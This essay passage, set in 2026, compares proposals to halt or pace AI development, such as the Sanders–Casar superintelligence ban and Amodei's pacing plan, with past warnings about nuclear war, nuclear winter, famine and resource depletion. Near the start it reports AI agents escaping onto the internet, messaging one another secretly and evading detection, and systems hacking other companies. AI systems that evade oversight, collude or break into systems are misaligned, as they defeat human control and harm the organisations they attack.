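*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, focuses on recent events to explain the proposed ban. It describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and went undetected for nearly two weeks. One message read, "We should obey collective". It adds that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that AI systems had escaped their control and hacked other companies. It quotes earlier promises by all three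 companies to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous. It doesn't cite MIRI's forecast.

The announcement came five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't have prompted it. The escaped agents can't have caused Sanders's initial fear of losing control of AI, because he had voiced it a year earlier. They may well have prompted his move from a moratorium on data centres in March to a ban on superintelligence in September, though AI also improved a great deal in those months.

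Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

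This definition is broad enough to include AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Chatbots already deceive people, so the ban, read strictly, might cover products that millions of people use.

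The bill might therefore be stricter than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing models. But the treaty limits computing power, while the bill relies on what a system can do, and regulators might discover some of its abilities only after a company had trained it.

Sanders held a private briefing for senators from both parties on 16 September, a week before he and Casar released the bill. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists three speakers, none of whom works for MIRI: Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

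Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Both supported a ban, though they are much less certain of doom than Yudkowsky.

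Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but even he wanted "a more measured approach".

### Rules for smaller dangers

Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that people in Washington thought only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting it. Cruz said it would deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

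Coxon had warned that AI itself could kill everyone, but Cruz described the bill that politicians thought they could pass as one about weapons. That focus may have been good politics, since more Americans worry about misuse than about rogue AI, but the bill wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "a new chapter in AI capabilities" made national safety rules necessary, and that Congress should put action ahead of perfect policy. A company that expects regulation has an interest in helping to write it, so his support is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted strict rules.

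The US government had acted against Anthropic earlier in the year. In April, the company withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration responded with an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. When Anthropic released a weaker version called Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using it, which forced the company to disable both models. By November, Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model.

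Export controls are binding, unlike the reviews, and the US government used them to make Anthropic withdraw a frontier model from users on national security grounds. The episode suggests that the government already has part of the "off switch" that MIRI wanted, although the controls didn't stop Anthropic from training its next model.

Some states moved faster than Congress. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan. Both were possible 2028 presidential candidates, and Cappelletti saw the election as one reason for the rush of proposals.

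### Pacing instead of a halt

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow development down, which resembles MIRI's off switch more than its halt. Some of the demand for government action came from people whose own work the government would be restricting.

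Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but he called for a slowdown in September and set out a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

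Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay carries more weight than a signature because it set back the company's own work, but Anthropic chose its length and continued smaller-scale research. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days.

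Amodei and MIRI disagree because their forecasts differ. Amodei puts the risk far lower than MIRI does, and he seems to think companies can reduce it with more time and better testing. MIRI believes nobody can align superintelligence with present methods, in which case waiting 90 days between models would only postpone the disaster.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Where | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
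| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that makes AI training more efficient | The US and China first, then worldwide | No end date, perhaps decades |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientists broadly agree it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
| Data centre moratorium bill | New AI data centres | United States, with export limits | Congress passes safeguards |
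| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and temporarily all advanced AI development | United States, while seeking agreements abroad | Ban permanent, pause until safety rules exist |
| Employees' letter | Nothing immediately, but it asks for tools to slow automated AI development | International | Not specified |
| Amodei's plan | Training that the government judges too risky | Frontier AI companies | Case by case, plus waits of 60 to 90 days |

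The ban on superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill would last longer than MIRI's halt, since MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually.

### Trump and superintelligence

President Trump rejected the warnings at first. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. He told the assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

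Yudkowsky's warning is that nobody wins. Trump had adopted the word without the danger.

Trump then became somewhat less dismissive. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). The national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, leads it. In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

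It is unclear from Trump's remarks why his tone changed. Coxon, the escaped agents and the heads of AI companies had all been in the news, and an election was approaching. His concern about China is much clearer, because he mentioned it repeatedly. Sanders thought Trump was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

The White House also opposed the mildest of the industry's proposals. Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Because the White House rejects pacing, it is unlikely to accept a halt.

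### A warning from Beijing

The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

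The essay says that AI could threaten human survival, not that it almost certainly would, and it is not a policy. Its concern about models escaping control matches what Sanders said about OpenAI's agents, but there is no evidence that MIRI influenced the essay. It still matters to the argument for a halt because the main American objection is that China would carry on regardless. A warning of extinction in an official journal gives Americans some reason to doubt this, though a rival could also publish such warnings to encourage Americans to slow down.

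### What held politicians back

Several people who could slow AI development have said they would if others did. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis as supporting a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. A treaty is meant to solve this trust dilemma. The condition also lets everyone support restraint while waiting for someone else to go first. Roll Call reports that some in the industry objected for this reason to the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill.

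Some lawmakers doubt that Congress can do anything useful about AI. An article from Rep. Dave Min's office describes a meeting where House members discussed their fears about the technology. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects. Rep. Maxwell Frost said, "I don't have faith in this institution". As with other fear appeals, frightening such lawmakers further will probably achieve little unless they also believe a law or treaty would work.

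Some policymakers may find a 10% chance of extinction alarming enough to support a halt. Sanders proposed a ban because experts told him there was a real chance of losing control of AI and because AI systems then escaped. He didn't need to believe that doom was 98% likely. MIRI's near-certainty may have helped by making other proposals look moderate or by influencing his advisers, but nobody has shown that it did either.

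Sanders's answer to the problem of China is to negotiate, as leaders did in the Cold War. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, saw the need to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev, and that leaders could do something similar now. Miotti also compares his proposed treaty with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which many people once thought hopeless. But Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating over weapons that already existed and whose effects were known from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

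## Nuclear warnings from 1945 to the 1980s

By the time Reagan and Gorbachev began negotiating, scientists had been warning for forty years that nuclear weapons would bring catastrophe unless rival governments agreed to limits. In 1946 a group of physicists forecast that another war would destroy civilisation and asked for international control of atomic energy. In 1960 the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow said that bombs would go off within ten years unless countries restricted them. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could freeze much of the world.

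No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But governments never adopted the physicists' plan, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

Three months after Hiroshima, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT warned of an atomic arms race. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reports that they wanted "international cooperation of an unprecedented kind" but did not propose a plan. The next spring, Einstein, Oppenheimer, Bohr and others contributed to *One World or None*, a book of essays that sold about 100,000 copies. In one chapter the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, imagined a similar bomb exploding over Manhattan.

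The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired, began raising $1 million in November 1946 to publicise six statements. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed them in full. According to the committee, other nations could work out how to make atomic bombs, there was no military defence against them, and preparing for atomic war was futile. It warned that countries would use the bombs if war broke out, and that this would "surely destroy our civilization". The committee saw no solution except international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war.

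The forecast depended on there being a war, but Einstein expected one. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes his view that as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, "war is inevitable". Together, the two claims meant that civilisation was doomed unless nations gave up some of their sovereignty. Einstein wanted the United States to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government. He still had some hope, and wrote to potential donors that "an informed citizenry will act for life and not death" (Einstein, 1947).

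### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee on international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, which relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as research, under licence.

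The consultants didn't think inspections alone would be enough. If countries could run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to prove that somebody was secretly diverting material, whereas if only the authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would alert the others, which would also have plants on their territory.

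Under the proposal, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would have had to share knowledge and facilities that no other country had. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that this would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, but said the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then work out the controls.

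Each side asked the other to take the first big risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether others were building bombs. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, so he might not have accepted any version.

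### Did fear feed the arms race?

The historian Paul Boyer thinks the atomic scientists' campaign helped produce the arms race they feared. In *Fallout*, Boyer (1998) describes how deliberately the scientists set out to frighten people. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little". A 1947 article in Reader's Digest described an imaginary radioactive mist over New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing, including looters shot by the National Guard.

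The campaigners expected frightened citizens to demand the abolition of atomic weapons. Many citizens instead decided they would be safest if the United States had more and bigger bombs than anyone else. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

People turned to the protection that seemed available, as research on fear appeals would suggest. The scientists' remedy needed Stalin's agreement, but the United States could build more bombs by itself.

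Boyer can't show how Americans would have reacted if the scientists had kept quiet. The Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe, the Soviet bomb and the Korean War all gave Americans reasons to want more weapons. Boyer also had a political purpose when he wrote, because he was involved in the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals and disliked how its speakers terrified their audiences. His best evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and had been prominent in the original campaign. Rabinowitch had little to gain from calling his own campaign worse than a failure, but in 1951 he wrote that the scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

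The scientists were right that the secret would not last. Participants in a conference soon after the war thought other nations could have a bomb in three to five years, and the Soviet Union took four. The claim that any war would become atomic was wrong. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs. Nobody knows whether civilisation would survive an all-out war between nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

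### Snow's ten years

In December 1960 Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that countries could either accept restrictions on nuclear weapons, starting with a test ban, or face a faster arms race. He admitted that restrictions were risky because no agreement could guarantee complete security. Without them, he said, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and he called it a certainty that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

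He reasoned that if enough states have enough weapons, accident, folly or madness will eventually set one off. Suppose the chance of this is r each year. The chance that it happens at least once in ten years is then

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰

Snow could have been 99% sure of an explosion within ten years only if the annual risk was about 37%. At 1% a year, the chance is about 10% over ten years and 55% over eighty. His reasoning is a good argument that a constant risk becomes serious if people tolerate it for long enough, but it doesn't support his ten-year deadline.

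Snow's forecast may have helped prevent what it predicted. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took the first step he had recommended, signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Boyer argues that public fear played a crucial part in this, but the fear was of strontium-90 and other radioactive fallout from tests, which had started to reach pastures and rivers. Test-ban talks had also begun in 1958, two years before Snow's speech.

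The test ban didn't limit how many bombs a country could own. The American stockpile grew from about 18,600 warheads in 1960 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one from about 1,600 in 1960 to about 11,600 in 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in March 1970, only nine months before Snow's deadline. By then, fewer countries had built bombs than he expected, which may have lowered the risk. But the superpowers' arms race continued much as he feared, and still no bomb had gone off in the way he meant.

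Luck helped avert nuclear disaster. Less than a month after the speech, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. A government weapons-safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. After bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in several hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion.

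That last result was partly due to good engineering, since designers had tried to make sure that an accidental detonation of the explosives would not set off a nuclear one. After the Greenland crash, the United States also stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. People were reducing the risk, but mostly in response to accidents rather than to Snow. He was wrong to be certain, though the near misses suggest that the danger was real.

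### A frozen summer

Nuclear winter was a forecast of what would happen after a nuclear war. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would send up black smoke. Sunlight would warm the smoke and make it rise further, a process called self-lofting. The smoke could stay above the rain clouds for months, keeping sunlight from the ground.

*Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983 by Richard Turco, Sagan and three others, estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. (The drop in its main example was about 35°C, but some popular accounts mistake the resulting temperatures for the size of the drop.) It also estimated that even 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, could keep land temperatures below freezing for months if exploded over city centres.

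The model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it left out winds that would bring warmer air from the oceans. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, estimated that including these winds might shrink a 40°C temperature drop to 30°C. He ignored this correction "to provide a small margin of safety", though he also ignored some effects that would have made the cooling worse. He was confident of a climatic disaster but less sure of extinction, and a companion paper he wrote with biologists concluded only that human extinction could not be ruled out.

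Sagan wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals by more than 90%. They had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meaning those designed to hit each other's homelands. He put the threshold for a nuclear winter at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, and argued that no combination of madness and malfunction could cause one if the arsenals were below it.

If Sagan was right about nuclear winter, a country that destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack would still freeze and starve. His forecast, like MIRI's, implied that no country would benefit from going first.

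### Later models

In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*. Their three-dimensional model predicted much milder and shorter cooling, more like autumn than winter, and they gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". They still thought a war could disrupt farming enough to starve people in countries far from the fighting. Browne (1990) reports in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* that the five original authors had also lowered their estimates by 1990.

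*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the research up to 2020. The studies' results are hard to compare because some report temperatures over land and others report global averages.

| Study | War | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20°C after a month |
| Improved models, early 1990s | Large war | Land cools by 10–20°C |
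| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | Large war, 150 million tonnes of smoke | World cools by 7–8°C for years, with 45% less rain and snow |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India–Pakistan | World cools by about 1.25°C for years, with 10% less rain and snow |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2018 | India–Pakistan | Modest effects for a few years, no nuclear winter |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020 | India–Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than in some earlier studies |

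The Los Alamos team and its critics disagree about how much fuel a city contains and whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, which pulls in air from all sides and drives smoke very high. Scouras and colleagues consider the science unresolved. The original forecasts probably overstated the cooling, but most models still predict that a large nuclear war would cool the world dangerously.

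### What the leaders heard

Sagan published the warning in a cover story for Parade, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, almost two months before the paper in Science came out. The story reached more than 10 million Americans. Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to study the subject.

Reagan had evidently heard about nuclear winter. In a February 1985 interview with the New York Times, he said that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner, and he recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. But he also used nuclear winter to argue for his planned missile defence system, which Sagan opposed. The Pentagon's 1985 report concluded that the findings only strengthened the case for existing policy.

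Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. In 2000 Gorbachev told an interviewer that scientists' models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. These statements may overstate the scientists' influence, because a leader has reasons to praise a famous American scientist at a summit and to remember his own motives as noble. The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public sign that nuclear winter had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence.

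The superpowers did disarm a great deal, agreeing in 1987 to scrap their ground-launched medium-range missiles and in 1991 to cut their strategic weapons. But Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending, and the Cold War was ending. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms policy. The cuts also left the arsenals well above Sagan's threshold. The New START treaty of 2010 still allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, or 3,100 in total.

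### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Sagan warned on the television programme Nightline that burning oil wells could have effects like those of the 1815 eruption of the volcano Tambora. That eruption caused "the year without a summer". Discover (1992) quotes him as saying that starvation in South Asia "seems to be in the cards".

Iraqi troops set more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait on fire. The sky darkened and local temperatures fell by as much as 20 degrees Fahrenheit, but the Asian monsoon did not fail. Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reports that the atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs concluded the smoke had neither warmed nor cooled the globe. The smoke rose no more than three or four miles, about half the height needed for a nuclear winter. It was also about half as dark as expected, so it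 absorbed less sunlight, and its particles mixed with water, which probably helped rain wash them out.

John Birks, who co-wrote the 1982 paper that first drew attention to smoke, also overestimated the danger. Stars and Stripes (1991) quotes him as saying that lighting 300 to 500 wells would have significant climatic effects. British and German teams with more complex models were much more accurate, predicting local cooling and a normal monsoon.

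The fires in Kuwait produced less than 1% of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war, so they were a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. They did provide a fair test of Sagan's forecast about Kuwait and of some assumptions about smoke that he had used for both Kuwait and nuclear winter. He later admitted that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

His critics cited the failure for decades. Fred Singer, who had debated him on Nightline, raised it in an Independent Institute essay that called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science". American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) used it to mock the 1983 model.

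But the theory's reputation had suffered long before the Kuwait fires. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". By 1987 researchers were publishing only one or two major papers on it a year. Sagan's forecast about Kuwait, unlike his forecasts about nuclear war, could be tested within months, and its failure gave people who already distrusted him a simple example of his being wrong.

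### Asking rivals to stop together

The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to catch up before the United States gave anything away. The United States would face a similar problem if it offered China a halt to superintelligence while still holding the lead in AI models. The Acheson-Lilienthal report gave a good answer to this problem when it argued that a lead that will soon disappear is worth trading for security. America's lead in AI may be just as short-lived. A halt would also require less than the Baruch Plan in one respect, because neither government has superintelligence yet and so neither would have to destroy a weapon it already relied on.

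Negotiators reached agreement on the 1963 test ban by leaving out underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for such tests, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors because each country could detect the other's tests from abroad. Boyer finds that Americans paid less attention to the nuclear threat after the ban, although both countries kept testing underground and building bombs. Supporters of a halt have reason to worry that an agreement on pacing AI could calm the public in the same way.

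The nuclear winter debate shows how hard it is for rivals to share a warning. Soviet officials declared the theory proven and used it to demand that the United States accept Soviet arms proposals, so some American officials took their statements as propaganda. In its 1985 report, the Pentagon complained that the Soviets "mirror back to us our own technical analysis". American officials could be just as suspicious of Chinese warnings about superintelligence, even sincere ones.

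The 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev let each country send inspectors to the other's missile bases, so neither leader had to determine whether the other believed in nuclear winter. Soviet leaders had resisted such inspections for decades.

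## Forecasts of famine, ozone loss, computer failure and epidemics

Forecasts that give a date or a measurable quantity are easier to judge than scientists' forecasts about an all-out nuclear war, which nobody can check. In 1968 a biologist announced that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans was destroying the ozone layer. Programmers in the 1990s expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000. In 2014 and 2020 epidemiologists calculated how many people Ebola and COVID-19 would infect or kill if nobody did anything more to stop them.

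The forecasters all wanted to change what people did. Only the ozone warning led to a binding worldwide agreement to stop making something, which is roughly what MIRI wants for AI.

### "The battle to feed all of humanity is over"

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever crash programmes anyone started, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He thought people could still avoid worse disasters later, but only if governments controlled population growth, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed.

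The book also contains three stories about the next fifteen years, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". He later complained that people quoted them as predictions, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. His complaint is fair about the stories, but the book's opening has no such caveat. Even in the most optimistic story, as many as half a billion people starve. In 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years.

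Ehrlich doubted that Americans would act on his warning, but he hoped his readers might improve the chances from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. That is a gain of about 3.3 bits on the log-odds scale Yudkowsky proposed in "Death with Dignity".

Famines killed four to five million people in the 1970s, mostly because of wars. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich's figure was at least 40 times too high. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, yet the share of people who go hungry has fallen from about one in four to about one in ten.

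The main reason was the Green Revolution, in which governments and research institutes gave farmers in poor countries high-yield wheat and rice, along with pesticides and machinery. Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when *The Population Bomb* appeared, so the forecast failed because it was wrong, not because it frightened people into growing more food. But Kovarik (2026) points out in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the Green Revolution, agreed with Ehrlich that higher yields were only a temporary reprieve.

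### What India did

Ehrlich ended his book by asking what would happen if he was wrong. He answered that people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts." He compared his proposals to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer loses little if God doesn't exist.

He left out the people governments would force to take part. Earlier in the book, he wrote that when an Indian official suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, the United States should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He also supported cutting off food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, an idea he took from the writers William and Paul Paddock, who thought India was probably one of those countries.

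India adopted coercive sterilisation during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended normal democratic government. In many states, officials withheld ration cards, water, electricity and medical care from people who refused the operation, and schools could expel their children. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports that doctors sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, nearly twice the official target of 4.3 million. In September 1976 alone they sterilised 1.7 million, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to The Luminary, a Lancaster University magazine.

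Public anger at the compulsory programme contributed to Gandhi's defeat in the 1977 election, and the next government returned to voluntary family planning (Downie, 2023, *India Adopts Compulsory Birth Control*). Besides harming its victims, the programme therefore set back the cause it was meant to serve.

It is harder to say how far Ehrlich was responsible. According to Prakash's *The Emergency Package*, Indian enthusiasm for population control dates from the 1930s, and the Ford Foundation was backing it on a large scale by the mid-1960s. Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* reports that the World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation and that the United States made food aid conditional on progress in population control. Ehrlich's book probably strengthened foreign support for a policy that India already had. He denied responsibility for the abuses and had not called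 for their brutality, but he did recommend compulsion, and his certainty about the famine made compulsion look like the humane choice.

MIRI's proposed halt differs in many ways, but its supporters could make the same mistake if such a grim forecast leads them to ignore the harm that drastic measures can cause.

### Ehrlich's reputation

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over the next decade. Ehrlich lost and sent him a cheque for $576.07. The bet was a poor test of their disagreement, since the same prices had risen in earlier decades and rose again in the 1990s, but Ehrlich's critics could cite it as a memorable defeat.

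Ehrlich kept his standing among scientists and won many prestigious awards for his research on evolution and ecology. In 2009 he said that his book had been "way too optimistic". When he died in March 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* called him "unwaveringly wrong about everything" and criticized journalists for never having stopped treating him as an expert.

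The argument was still going on in December, when Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a tribute in a leading scientific journal for giving Ehrlich's most famous book only one paragraph and putting the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. A forecaster can evidently keep the respect of colleagues for decades while much of the public comes to see him as a standard example of false alarm.

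### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) appeared four years after Ehrlich's book. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and industrialists. The opening chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, includes a riddle about a lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. Someone who waits until it covers half the pond has only one day left to cut it back.

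The researchers built a computer model of the world, later known as World3, that linked population, industrial capital, food, pollution and resources such as metals and oil. They ran it, then changed the assumptions and ran it again.

| Assumption | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| No major change in how the world works | Resources run short, industry collapses and population falls |
| The same, with twice the resources | Pollution causes a collapse instead |
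| Births equal deaths from 1975 | Industry grows quickly, then runs out of resources |
| The same, and industrial capital stops growing in 1985 | No sudden collapse, though resources slowly run down |

These are conditional forecasts. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and deliberately omitted the vertical scales. They said that if the system didn't change in any major way, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century".

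People often remember the report for predicting that the world would run out of oil by the early 1990s. That idea comes from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they last

ln(rs + 1) / r

years. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9%:

ln(0.039 × 31 + 1) / 0.039 ≈ 20 years

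The next column assumed five times the known reserves, which gave 50 years. For gold the two figures were 9 and 29 years. The text warned that price, mining technology and substitutes would also matter, but most readers notice a table of dates more than the warning beside it. Known reserves are also a bad guide to how much oil exists, because companies look for more as they need it. The table listed 455 billion barrels. Half a century later, despite all the oil pumped in between, known reserves were about 1.7 trillion barrels.

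Meadows and colleagues were more definite about population. They expected around 7 billion people by 2000 unless deaths rose sharply, but there were about 6.1 billion, a moderate error for a thirty-year forecast. Their forecast was too high because birth rates fell faster than they expected.

Nobody can yet say whether the collapse scenarios were right, because the model runs to 2100. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared real data with four scenarios. Earlier comparisons by another researcher had found the closest match with a scenario that ended in collapse. Such matches are weak evidence while the scenarios still resemble one another, and a model that accurately tracks the growth before a collapse can still be wrong about the collapse.

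The report had little effect on policy when judged by its own goals, since no major government tried to stop economic growth. Its sequels received far less attention, according to the Ecologic Institute. People now often cite it alongside Ehrlich's book as a failed prophecy, and Recht compares both with forecasts of AI doom. The label is fair to Ehrlich's book, but it mistakes the report's scenarios for predictions.

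### The ozone layer

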